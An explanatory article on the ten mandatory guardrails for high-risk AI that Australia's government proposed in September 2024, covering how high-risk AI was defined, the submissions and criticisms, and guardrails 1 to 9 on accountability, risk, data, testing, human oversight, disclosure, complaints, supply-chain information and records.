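# The Ten Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Proposed by Ed Husic in 2024

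## Origins, and which AI the proposal covered (2023 to September 2024)

The ten mandatory guardrails were legal obligations that the Australian Government proposed in September 2024 for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk artificial intelligence (AI). Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, released them for comment in a proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). Among other things, organisations would have had to test their systems, manage the risks and tell people when AI was in use. Parliament never enacted the guardrails. Much of the early argument about them was over which AI counts as high-risk.

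### From discussion paper to proposals paper

In June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Husic published a discussion paper on whether Australia's laws and institutions were fit to govern AI. In the accompanying media release, *Safe and responsible AI*, he presented it as a step to "build trust and public confidence in these critical technologies". Consultation ran until 4 August. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, and heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

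The Australian Government responded to the consultation on 17 January 2024 in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). Submitters broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups preferred changes to existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more inclined to new ones. The government undertook to consider mandatory rules for high-risk settings and to leave low-risk uses "largely unimpeded", but it had not settled how to distinguish the two. The 2023 discussion paper had tied high risk to impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and gave surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024) listed unresolved questions, including which systems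 the rules would cover, who would bear the duties and whether there would be exceptions or outright bans.

Husic gave these questions to a temporary AI Expert Group of twelve, which first met on 2 February 2024. Its members came from fields including computer science, law and ethics, and included the AI researcher Toby Walsh, the legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property (Husic, 2024, *New artificial intelligence expert group*). The group was due to finish on 30 June. According to InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI*, the government extended its term to the end of September, and two industry bodies, the Australian Information Industry Association and the Tech Council of Australia, attended as observers.

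The proposals paper appeared on 5 September 2024, together with a Voluntary AI Safety Standard that businesses could follow straight away. It contained a definition of high-risk AI, the ten guardrails and three options for putting them into law. Comments closed on 4 October. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, an advocacy group that backed the paper's broad direction complained that this was less than half the time allowed in 2023 and too little to coordinate a joint view with its allies. By 17 October, 275 submissions had nonetheless been published, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

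### The case for acting before harm occurs

Husic's argument for binding rules was as much economic as protective. In *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic called low trust "a handbrake against the uptake of technology" and announced that the days of self-regulation were gone. At the September launch, Husic (2024) said in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* that Australia needed more people to use AI, and "to do that we need to build trust". The release cited a Tech Council estimate that generative AI alone could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year to the economy by 2030. Husic answered the worry that regulation would stifle innovation by saying that medicines and airlines keep improving under strict rules.

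The evidence that legal protection would raise trust, and that trust would raise adoption, was indirect. In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Husic cited work by the University of Queensland and KPMG in which less than half of the public believed that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. He also cited a National AI Centre index, which found that around 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI, but less than a third followed best practice. These figures show that trust was low and practice patchy, but they don't measure whether legal duties would raise trust, or how much more trust would raise use. The interim response had also listed low trust alongside a lack of skills, inadequate IT infrastructure, financial barriers and regulatory uncertainty. Still, industry accepted the link at the time. InnovationAus reported that Simon Bush, chief executive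 of the Australian Information Industry Association, urged the government to enact the guardrails quickly to "facilitate AI adoption".

The department's reasons for preventative (ex ante) rules, which an organisation must meet before harm occurs, had more to do with the limits of existing law. Australian privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination statutes already apply to AI, but many are based on the assumption that a human made the decision. A person with a legal claim may be unable to show how an opaque system reached its result, or may not know that a system was involved. Regulators can see little of how developers train their models. Harm can spread quickly and affect whole groups as well as individuals. The department did not want to wait for "lengthy, often costly, litigation" to change industry practice. It pointed to the precautionary principle in food safety, pharmaceuticals and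 chemicals regulation, and to Australia's therapeutic goods regime, which already imposes safety duties before a product reaches the market. The guardrails would have added to existing obligations without replacing any.

The paper's examples support its concerns about discrimination better than its concerns about catastrophe. It cites a hiring program that favoured men, which Amazon dropped, and a 2019 study of a system that falsely matched African American faces up to 100 times more often than Caucasian ones. On catastrophe, the department named weaponisation as a danger but conceded that the likelihood and severity of humans losing control of autonomous systems remained unclear. Its argument there rested on uncertainty. Policymakers usually invoke a precautionary approach in such cases, and critics of such approaches usually object.

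### Developers, deployers and end-users

The duties would have fallen on developers and deployers, which could be organisations or individuals. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service to its own staff or to customers. The paper distinguished a model, the mathematical engine, from a system, the usable product around it. For example, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system.

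The proposal defined "end-user" unusually broadly, as anyone who consumes an AI-based product, interacts with it or is affected by it after deployment. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool would be an end-user even if they never used the tool. End-users would have had no duties under the guardrails.

One organisation can be both developer and deployer, and the word "adapts" makes the boundary between the two unclear. A bank that buys a model and retrains it on its own records has adapted it. The department asked how much a deployer should be able to change a system before it takes on a developer's obligations. It noted that the EU AI Act of 2024 draws the line at substantially modifying the system or selling it under one's own name.

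### High-risk by use

An AI system could qualify as high-risk in two ways: through its use, or because it involved a general-purpose model. For uses that are known or foreseeable, the organisation itself would have made the assessment, having regard to six principles:

- (a) the risk of unjustified adverse impacts on an individual's rights under Australian human rights law, and on rights in Australia's international obligations;
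- (b) the risk of harm to a person's safety or health, mental health included;
- (c) the risk that a person suffers legal disadvantage, defamation or something comparably serious;
- (d) the risk of harm to groups of people, including the rights that cultural groups hold collectively;
- (e) the risk of harm to Australia as a whole: its society, economy and environment, and the rule of law;
- (f) how severe and how widespread the harms in (a) to (e) would be.

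Principle (a) refers to international law because Australia, unlike Canada or the EU, has no single federal charter of rights. For (b), the department gave the example of an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who were then undertreated. Principle (c) covers access to housing, finance and other essential services, especially where people cannot opt out. Principle (d) was meant to protect First Nations people and other marginalised groups. Principle (e) covers harms with no single victim, such as election deepfakes or badly designed automated environmental approvals.

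Almost any system carries some risk under one of the other five principles, so whether it counts as high-risk depends on principle (f). This principle covers how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether it would fall disproportionately on some of them and how well the organisation has mitigated it. The paper set no scores or cut-offs, and organisations were to weigh the principles as a whole.

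The department's workplace examples show how the weighing might go. An automated service that scans CVs and determines whether a person is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it can close off access to work and discriminate against certain groups. A system that pre-fills payroll information from existing time and attendance data would probably not be. Both are used in employment and handle employees' or applicants' data, but the CV scanner assesses a person, while the payroll tool copies facts the employer already holds. Automated rostering falls between them. It could become high-risk if, for example, the system did not account for an employee's caring duties and so kept that person out of work. The risk of facial recognition also depends on how it is used. Unlocking one's own phone is not necessarily high-risk, but using a face match to decide who gets a government service may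 well be.

### High-risk because general-purpose

The principles work only where someone can foresee how the AI will be used. To cover the remaining cases, the department proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It defined these, drawing on a Canadian bill, as models that people can use or adapt for a range of purposes, directly or inside other systems. It reasoned that people can apply such models in contexts they weren't designed for, and that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it.

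The paper was inconsistent about which GPAI models it covered. Its introduction to the definition describes the category as covering "only" advanced, highly capable GPAI models, but the proposal eleven pages later covers all of them. The consultation questions also left the matter open, asking whether the guardrails should apply to all GPAI models (question 6) and what might mark some of them out as high-risk (question 7). At the launch, Husic made a milder claim than the proposal, saying that generative AI was "more likely to be high risk".

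One candidate in question 7 was the amount of computation that a developer spends on training, with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A common approximation gives the total as six times the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. The six is made up of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out the correction. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

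6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

Training such a model takes well over the lower threshold of compute, but little more than a third of the higher one. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, its developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. The choice of exponent would therefore decide whether a very large model was covered. A compute threshold is easy to check, but the compute used to train a model is at best a rough guide to what the model can do. The department also offered the six principles, or advice from a scientific panel or from government, as indicators.

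### Objections to the scope

The EU had adopted a list of high-risk uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, credit and law enforcement, and Canada had proposed one. The department preferred principles because a list could include harmless uses within a listed area and become outdated as the technology changes. It did not rule out a list, and asked what should go on one.

Many respondents wanted more certainty than principles alone could give. Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) called for a list of high-risk settings. Science and Technology Australia (2024) wanted an Australian AI Act to contain both the principles and a specific list of uses. The employers' association Ai Group (2024) supported principles but asked for worked examples. It also objected to treating risk as all or nothing, and suggested graded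 ratings like those for bushfire danger. Swinburne University of Technology also favoured principles, but thought the draft principles read more like a set of issues to consider. The consumer group CHOICE wanted to adopt the principles and add a category of "unacceptable risk" for practices that the law should prohibit, a possibility the department had raised in its own questions.

Principles leave the classification to the organisation that would bear the burden of a "high-risk" answer, a weakness that these exchanges only partly addressed. Submitters in 2023 had already warned that self-assessment would underestimate risk. A list of high-risk uses gives organisations less discretion but captures more systems by accident.

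The department suggested a partial solution for low-risk uses that the definition would capture by accident. The EU AI Act exempts some uses within its listed areas, for instance where a system performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. The department said a similar mechanism might suit Australia and asked for examples of such low-risk uses.

The University of Sydney did not think its own chatbots, which were built on GPAI models, were risky enough to need legislation. It also asked whether the proposal covered only the models themselves or every system built on them, which would include thousands of ordinary products. CHOICE, by contrast, wanted all GPAI systems designated high-risk. The department defended its broad proposal partly by arguing that most highly capable models come from overseas, so alignment with other jurisdictions would keep compliance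 costs down. But those jurisdictions differed. Canada's bill applied its rules to all GPAI, while the EU had a basic set of duties for every model and further ones for those posing "systemic risk". The department left room for something like the EU's tiers by asking whether a subset of the guardrails, or different ones, might suit some models.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* criticised how the paper distinguished narrow AI from GPAI. The paper defined narrow AI as a system that needs re-designing before it can serve other problems, and GPAI as a model that can be adapted to them, but the difference between adapting and re-designing is unclear. A simple statistical model that classifies flowers can be reworked to classify trees, and on one reading that makes it general-purpose. The example is a little contrived,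 but it shows a real gap in the wording. A computing threshold would close the gap, since a flower classifier falls many orders of magnitude short of 10^25 operations.

The Reserve Bank had another concern, closer to its daily work, that a threshold would not resolve. Economists have long used machine-learning models as one input among many in forecasts and policy advice. The bank could not tell whether such a model would be high-risk when human judgement and other evidence also shaped the decision, and it feared that this uncertainty would deter useful analysis. The CV scanner example offers little guidance here because the scanner makes the determination itself.

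The department proposed to treat defence and national security applications of AI separately from civilian ones, as the United States and the EU do. It asked respondents whether defence and national security uses should form their own category.

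## Guardrails 1 to 5: accountability, risk, data, testing and human oversight (September 2024)

The first five guardrails concern how an organisation builds and runs a high-risk system. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted duties to fall on whoever was best equipped to deal with the risk at each stage, which depends on who has access to information such as training data and who can change the system. Attachment E of the proposals paper divided the guardrails between developers and deployers on that basis. A deployer that uses a model through an application programming interface (a connection to software running on the developer's computers) can change little about it, but one that downloads an open-source model can alter it. The department asked for advice on who should carry which duties in the open-source case.

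The department borrowed much of the guardrails' content from the EU AI Act and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and kept its descriptions short. *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*, by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, called the descriptions a high-level summary and referred readers to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard for detail, since the first nine guardrails are the same in both.

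### Guardrail 1: accountability

Guardrail 1 would have required developers and deployers to set up and publish an accountability process. The process would have covered the organisation's approach to legal compliance, its policies on data and risk, the roles and reporting lines of staff and contractors, and the training it gave them. For deployers, Attachment E emphasised who oversees and monitors the system once it is in use. Individuals could hold particular roles, but the organisation would have been accountable for compliance.

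The department modelled the accountability guardrail on section 12 of the amended Canadian bill, which covers accountability frameworks, and Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which covers quality management systems. Article 17 binds only providers, who are roughly the Australian paper's developers, so the department proposed to require more of deployers than Article 17 does. The paper was inconsistent about the duty to publish. One sentence limited it to cases where publication is in the public interest, such as when a system is widely used, but the next paragraph imposed it on everyone.

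Banks and insurers already have much of this in place. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, listed the governance and risk duties that licensees and company directors already owe. One of the laws it cited, the Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023, applies to individuals as well as companies. ASIC supported the guardrails but wanted the government to reconcile them with these laws without weakening any existing standard.

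Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University, quoted in Scimex's *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*, expected the first guardrail to put off many small firms, because it starts with compliance while they are still deciding whether to adopt AI. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), asked for lighter initial requirements that would grow with the firm, along with public funding for testing and legal help. The department's only concession was a line saying that accountability processes should take the size of the business into account. Neither De Silva nor the AIIA estimated what compliance would cost. A small firm using only low-risk tools would have had no obligations under the guardrails, so the burden would have depended heavily on how the government finally defined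 high-risk AI.

### Guardrail 2: risk management

Guardrail 2 would have required an organisation to use the six high-risk principles to identify what could go wrong and who would be affected. The organisation would then have had to remove each risk where possible and otherwise reduce it in proportion to its severity and likelihood. After release, it would have had to keep watching for new risks and checking that its measures worked. If a risk was severe enough, the organisation was to reconsider deploying the system for that purpose, but the department did not specify a level of risk that would have ruled out deployment.

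Developers of GPAI models would have had to manage the model's inherent flaws, such as biases and security vulnerabilities, in every client use they could foresee. Deployers would have had to follow the developer's instructions and manage the risks of their own use. For instance, if a recruitment agency bought a language model to rank applicants, the developer would have dealt with the model's general tendency to favour some groups, and the agency would have dealt with the effect on its own applicants.

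The department cited technical standards for this guardrail instead of a foreign statute, though Article 9 of the EU AI Act imposes a similar duty. The main standard was ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI and includes a method for assessing its impacts. A recognised standard gives companies clear steps to follow and may satisfy customers abroad, and the AIIA wanted Australia to align with it. But the Human Technology Institute's *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), from a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, warned that it was still unsettled what compliance with the standard meant. ISO/IEC 42001 also concerns an organisation's procedures, so a company could follow all of them and still release a CV scanner that performs badly.

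Shaanan Cohney, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, told Scimex that the whole list was too general and would produce a "compliance-driven culture", in which companies hire an auditor to tick off a spreadsheet. Paul Salmon of the University of the Sunshine Coast objected to guardrail 2 in particular, arguing that most current risk assessment methods are poorly suited to AI and that it was unclear how anyone would establish that a deployer had considered every relevant risk. Carolyn Semmler, a psychologist at the University of Adelaide, added that some risks appear only when people work with a system in a hospital or a law practice, so tests of the model alone will miss them. The Reserve Bank of Australia asked for a clear assessment method with examples of high, medium and low risk.

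Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), researchers who supported an AI Act, answered the charge of vagueness by proposing that Parliament enact the general duties and the government put the detail into binding instruments. The government could update these instruments without a new Act, so the rules could become more precise over time. This is a weaker answer to Salmon, who doubted that good methods yet existed for such instruments to prescribe.

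The Human Technology Institute also noted that none of the ten proposed guardrails expressly required organisations to consult the people their systems affect, although the tenth guardrail of the voluntary standard did. The department had recommended this in its commentary. The institute wanted to make consultation compulsory for government bodies and suggested adding it to guardrail 2 for private firms, though it accepted that small businesses would find it slow and expensive.

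### Guardrail 3: data

Guardrail 3 covered the security of AI systems and the data behind them. Data used to train, fine-tune or test a model would have had to be fit for purpose, representative and legally obtained. Training sets could not contain child sexual abuse material or intimate images shared without consent. Organisations would have had to document where their data came from and how they prepared it, check it for biases and protect it from attack. They would also have had to consider the principles of Indigenous Data Sovereignty, under which Indigenous peoples govern data about themselves, and of Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property. The duty to consider these principles was weak, and the department did not propose requiring organisations to obtain consent.

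Most of this work fell to developers. Deployers had to evaluate and safeguard only the data they added. The department took the list largely from Article 10 of the EU AI Act and from ISO/IEC 42001. In *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, found substantial overlap between the list and existing duties under Australian law to keep personal information accurate and secure.

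The Human Technology Institute thought deployers should bear more of the responsibility, and cited the case of Clearview AI. In 2021 the Information Commissioner found that the American company had breached Australian privacy law by collecting people's facial images from the web without consent. The commissioner also held the Australian Federal Police responsible for its own use of the tool, even though the police had not built it. The institute wanted deployers to make reasonable efforts to check that a developer had gathered its data lawfully, and wanted developers to give them enough information to do so.

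That was the information the technology industry least wanted to hand over. The guardrail said "Data sources must be disclosed", without specifying to whom or in what detail, and Attachment E mentioned only keeping records. The nearest EU rule, in Article 53, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The AIIA preferred testing outputs. It argued that full disclosure would expose trade secrets and wouldn't help deployers, because knowing what went into a model does not reveal how well it will do a particular job. Three weeks later, its *AI Copyright Submission* (2024) again warned against "indiscriminate disclosure". Output tests are the better guide to performance, but they can't show whether the developer had a right to the data, which was what authors and publishers wanted to know.

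The Copyright Agency (2024), which licenses published works on behalf of their owners, welcomed the duties to obtain data legally and to disclose sources, but it was unclear whether these duties would have led to payment. In Wolters Kluwer's *Australia's proposed Guardrails for High-Risk AI and Copyright Law*, the legal scholar Rita Matulionyte asked which country's law would decide whether a developer had obtained data legally. A company that copied web pages in the United States might rely on fair use, a broad American exception to copyright whose application to AI training was then before the courts. Australia has no such exception, and none for text and data mining either. Under Australian law, a developer might need permission from every rights holder, and Matulionyte saw no workable way to license material in the quantities that training requires. Under American law, the guardrail might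 give Australian authors little more than information about a developer's sources.

The department left these questions to the Attorney-General's Department, which sent its own discussion paper on copyright and AI transparency to a reference group in the same month. The questions remained open, and Simone and Wojciechowski (2025) noted that the legality of training would matter more widely if the guardrails ever took effect. By December 2025 the Copyright Agency was pursuing the same aim through government purchasing and funding. Its *Response to CAIRG 'Copyright and AI Consultation Paper'* (2025) asked the government to require legally sourced content in the AI products it buys and the AI development it funds.

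### Guardrail 4: testing and monitoring

Guardrail 4 would have required developers to test a model before release against "specific, objective and measurable performance metrics" and to keep monitoring and refining the system afterwards. A facial recognition developer, for example, would have had to measure accuracy for different social groups. Deployers would have monitored the system in use and looked for new risks, relying on information from the developer. The monitoring duty follows Article 72 of the EU AI Act.

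Developers of GPAI models would also have had to do adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous capabilities. The EU AI Act requires this only for models that pose systemic risk (Article 55). The Australian proposal covered all GPAI models, so the developer of a modest language model would have faced the same requirement as OpenAI.

An invented test of a CV-screening tool shows how much the guardrail left open. Suppose a developer runs the tool on 1,000 past applications, 600 from men and 400 from women, and it shortlists 150 of the men and 60 of the women:

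Men: 150 ÷ 600 = 25%

Women: 60 ÷ 400 = 15%

Ratio of women's rate to men's: 15% ÷ 25% = 0.6

The department required metrics but set no minimum ratio, so the guardrail gives no basis for deciding whether 0.6 is acceptable. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, is a sign of possible discrimination. If the men's rate stayed the same, the tool would have to shortlist 80 women instead of 60 to reach 0.8. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, used the 0.8 threshold in a study of Danish recruiters but warned that it reflects American practice and may not suit other places.

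A pass mark alone would not have been enough, because the ratio depends on which applicants the tester counts. Suppose that only 300 of the men and 120 of the women met the job's essential requirements, and that the tool shortlisted nobody else. It then chose half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women, which gives a ratio of 1.0. Kaya and Bogers call this kind of equality conditional demographic parity. The comparison is fairer if the requirements are fair. If the employer had required ten years of unbroken employment, the ratio would have left out many mothers.

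The number of applications matters too. With 1,000 applications, the ten-point gap between men and women is about 3.8 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 100 applications in the same proportions (15 of 60 men and 6 of 40 women), the ratio is still 0.6, but the gap is only 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. A small employer may never receive enough applications to test a tool it has bought.

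This is a reason to leave most testing to developers, as the Human Technology Institute proposed. Developers would guarantee a system's performance for stated uses, and deployers could rely on that guarantee unless they significantly altered the system or used it for something else. This would spare small firms a good deal of work, but an employer's applicants may differ from those in the developer's test even when the employer uses the tool as intended. Aaron Snoswell, a researcher in AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, told Scimex that evaluation could not be "one and done" and should be a continuing exchange between developers and the firms that use their models. ASIC was concerned that a deployer might breach its own legal duties because a developer had neglected its obligations, and wanted the law to provide for that case.

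Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University complained that competent software developers should already be doing what guardrails 3 and 4 would require. Shafiabady argued that bias would not be such a large problem if AI specialists knew how to remove it, and that the remedy was better training at universities.

### Guardrail 5: human oversight

Guardrail 5 would have required organisations to ensure that people could understand a high-risk system, oversee it and intervene where necessary. Developers were to build in ways to do this, and deployers were to give their overseers the skills to interpret the system's output and recognise its limitations. The department accepted that involving a person in real time is sometimes impractical and can make a system less reliable. In such cases, the developer was to design the system so that someone could review its outputs afterwards and reverse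 a decision.

In its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), the bank ANZ objected to the words "human control or intervention" in the guardrail's title. It did not see how anyone could control a process whose reasoning nobody can inspect, or a GPAI model that runs without human involvement. ANZ preferred the EU's term, "oversight". Article 14 requires providers to design for oversight, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign it to competent people. Attachment E already divided the work similarly. Allowing people to reverse decisions also partly answers the objection, since a bank can overturn a loan refusal without knowing why the model made it, although staff would still have little to guide them in choosing which refusals to overturn.

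In public remarks after the paper's release, Husic went further than the paper and raised the possibility of a "kill switch" for AI that did not behave as expected. The Human Technology Institute was wary of the idea and encouraged the government to think further about an emergency shutdown. It also recommended a separate guardrail requiring a plan for retiring systems safely. A kill switch would be used only after earlier safeguards had failed, and the institute thought testing and outside oversight from the start were likely to offer better protection.

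The institute nonetheless ranked guardrail 5 among the most important, because it believed that overseers with the right expertise could catch a system's mistakes. Later research gives this belief mixed support. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied how biased recommendations affect people who choose between job candidates. The 528 participants worked with simulated language models, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The trade publication HR Dive reported that people with no AI, or an unbiased one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. Those with a moderately biased AI shifted towards the group it favoured. When the bias was severe, participants' choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. According to *BiasLab* (2026), up to 90 per cent of choices followed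 the AI's preference. The experimenters' Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short.

Professional recruiters did better in the Danish study, though they didn't remove the bias. Kaya and Bogers examined 58,765 recruitment jobs at the portal Jobindex between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a recommender system offered recruiters a list of candidates, which they could consult or skip before searching the database themselves. Names, photographs and gender were hidden. Among the system's top recommendations, women's selection rate was 0.70 of men's. Among the candidates whom recruiters contacted from the list, it was 0.79, so the recruiters' choices closed less than a third of the gap to parity. When recruiters skipped the list and only searched, the ratio was 0.81, and when they used the list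 and then searched, it was 0.85 overall. Recruiters decided when to consult the list, so differences between the jobs may explain part of these results.

The contrast between the two studies fits a wider pattern. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and four that did not. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and stronger among online participants with little at stake. This supports the guardrail's emphasis on qualified overseers, but experts can also become inattentive. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when both used a high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced recruiters had stopped checking it closely.

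The information overseers see may matter as much as their training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and of screen design second. In the invented test above, the tool shortlists 210 people and rejects 790. A recruiter who reviews the shortlist might find no errors, because any women the tool wrongly rejected would not be on it. To find those errors, someone would have to read a sample of the rejected CVs or compare the shortlisting rates for men and women. Guardrail 5 called for overseers who could interpret a system's outputs, but it did not specify that they should see the rejections or have time to read them.

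## Guardrails 6 to 10: disclosure, complaints, supply chain, records and conformity (September 2024)

The last five guardrails cover what an organisation would have had to tell others about a high-risk system and how it would have shown compliance. They depend heavily on one another, as an invented example shows. A supermarket chain buys a CV-screening tool from a software company. The tool ranks one applicant low because she spent four years out of work looking after her children, and a recruiter who reads only the top of the ranking turns her down. In the proposals paper's terms, the software company is the developer, the supermarket is the deployer and the applicant is an end-user.

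### Guardrail 6: telling people about AI

Guardrail 6 would have required organisations to tell people when AI made or informed a decision relevant to them, and when they were dealing directly with an AI system. Organisations would also have had to make their best efforts to ensure that AI-generated text, images, audio and video could be detected as artificial. In Attachment E, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources assigned most of this work to deployers, but developers would have had to build in the means of labelling content "wherever technically feasible".

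The applicant would have depended on the duty to disclose AI-informed decisions. Without a notice, she would probably assume that a person had read her CV, and would have no reason to ask about a ranking. The supermarket could not have avoided the duty by saying that the recruiter made the decision, because the duty covered decisions that AI merely informed. The notice had to be clear and accessible, but the department did not specify whether it should come before or after the decision, or whether it should give reasons. The Human Technology Institute also wanted to require developers and deployers to be able to explain decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and deployers to tell the person affected how to get a human to review the decision.

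The EU AI Act contains versions of all three duties. The department cited Article 50 for each, although the duty to tell people about high-risk decisions is in Article 26(11). It also noted that the EU and Canada's bill applied the rules on chatbots and synthetic content to AI at any level of risk, whereas its own proposal covered only high-risk AI. Under the EU Act, a chatbot that gives out shop opening hours must disclose that it is AI unless this is obvious. In Australia, the same chatbot would probably have been exempt unless the rules for GPAI models extended to products built on them, which the department left unclear.

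The proposal required only best efforts on labelling because the technology was unfinished. One way to watermark text is to secretly split the vocabulary in half at each step and steer the model towards one half. A detector with access to the split then counts the tokens from the favoured half. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, there should be about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, so it almost certainly carries the watermark. In a 20-token passage, the same proportion would be 13 tokens, which ordinary text reaches about one time in eight. Short messages are therefore hard to identify, and rewording a long one weakens the signal.

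The department also described Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry standards group. The technology attaches a record to a file showing who made the file and whether they used AI. If someone strips out the record, an invisible watermark can lead back to it. The department preferred this to detecting fakes afterwards, when they may already have spread. But a forger can use software that attaches no credentials, so their absence proves little.

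Under the best-efforts standard, organisations would have chosen the methods they judged to be the best available, with reference to relevant standards. That was realistic, but a regulator would have found it hard to prove that a company should have done better. Aaron Snoswell, quoted by Scimex, nevertheless supported watermarking and labelling, and thought it critical to inform end-users, especially since they might now be other AI systems. The department's definition of end-user was broad but covered only people and organisations.

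In November 2025 the government issued *Being clear about AI-generated content*, voluntary guidance on labels, watermarks and metadata. It does not cover how to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system or that AI may affect a decision about them.

### Guardrail 7: complaints

Guardrail 7 would have required organisations to set up an internal complaints process, make someone responsible for human oversight and intervention when complaints came in, and give affected people enough information to contest an outcome. The department named no foreign model for it. The closest provision in the EU AI Act is probably Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain significant decisions.

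The usefulness of the process would have depended on how much the supermarket told the applicant. If she learned only that software had helped to rank candidates, she could do little more than say she disagreed. Knowing that the tool penalised gaps in employment, she could argue that this disadvantages mothers and has little to do with stacking shelves. The department set no deadline for the supermarket to reopen the decision, so she might have won the argument after someone else had taken the job.

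Attachment E gave developers no duty under guardrail 7. This makes some sense when a supermarket uses a software company's tool to rank applicants, because the supermarket makes the decision and the applicant has no dealings with the software company. But the supermarket may not know why the tool ranked an applicant low, and may be unable to correct it. The Human Technology Institute wanted the guardrail to make clear that both developers and deployers should provide genuine opportunities for review and remedy.

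The institute's larger concern was that an internal process leaves the organisation judging its own conduct. It cited consultations by the Australian Human Rights Commission, in which participants broadly agreed that people should be able to get an independent review of AI-informed decisions. It wanted people to be able to complain to regulators and go to court, and regulators to act on patterns that individual complaints revealed. It also suggested a "piggy-back" provision, modelled on Victoria's human rights charter, to support people who already had another legal claim.

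The department said guardrail 7 would work alongside existing avenues, such as consumer law and administrative law. Neither helps this applicant much, because she was not the supermarket's customer and the supermarket is not a government agency. Discrimination law fits better. The Human Rights Commission investigates and conciliates complaints of unlawful discrimination, but to make a convincing one she would need to know how the tool treated career breaks.

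### Guardrail 8: information along the supply chain

The supermarket, in turn, would need that information from the software company. Guardrail 8 would have required developers to tell deployers how to use a system and interpret its outputs, and to describe its capabilities, limitations and risks. The description had to cover the sources of the training data and the main design decisions that affected performance. Guardrail 3 would have required organisations to disclose their data sources, and guardrail 8 partly settled who would receive that information.

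Deployers would have had to report adverse incidents and significant model failures to the developer. If the supermarket upheld the applicant's complaint, its report could have led the software company to correct the tool for every employer that used it. Without such reports, each employer would treat the same fault as an isolated mistake. The department noted that developers "can then issue improvements", but it did not propose requiring them to do so or to warn their other customers.

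The developer's duties followed Article 13 of the EU AI Act and a Canadian proposal for model cards, short documents on a model's intended use, training data and performance. The deployer's duty to report risks resembles one in Article 26 of the EU Act. The Human Technology Institute endorsed the guardrail without asking for changes.

The weak point was that developers' disclosures had to take into account the protection of trade secrets. A software company might consider the weight its tool gives to career breaks a trade secret. The department did not say who would settle such a dispute, and if the company refused to disclose the weighting, the supermarket would have no explanation to pass on. The supermarket could still learn a good deal without access to the code by running the applicant's CV through the tool with and without the gap and comparing the rankings.

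### Guardrail 9: records

Guardrail 9 would have required organisations to keep records throughout a system's life and hand them to the authorities on request. The records had to include:

- a general description of the system;
- its design specifications, with testing methods and results;
- a description of the datasets and where they came from;
- an assessment of the human oversight measures;
- a detailed account of the system's capabilities and limitations;
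- the risk management processes and the measures taken to reduce risk.

Developers would have had to keep most of these records and document their design decisions. Attachment E would have required deployers to keep only "records relevant to the system's deployment and use".

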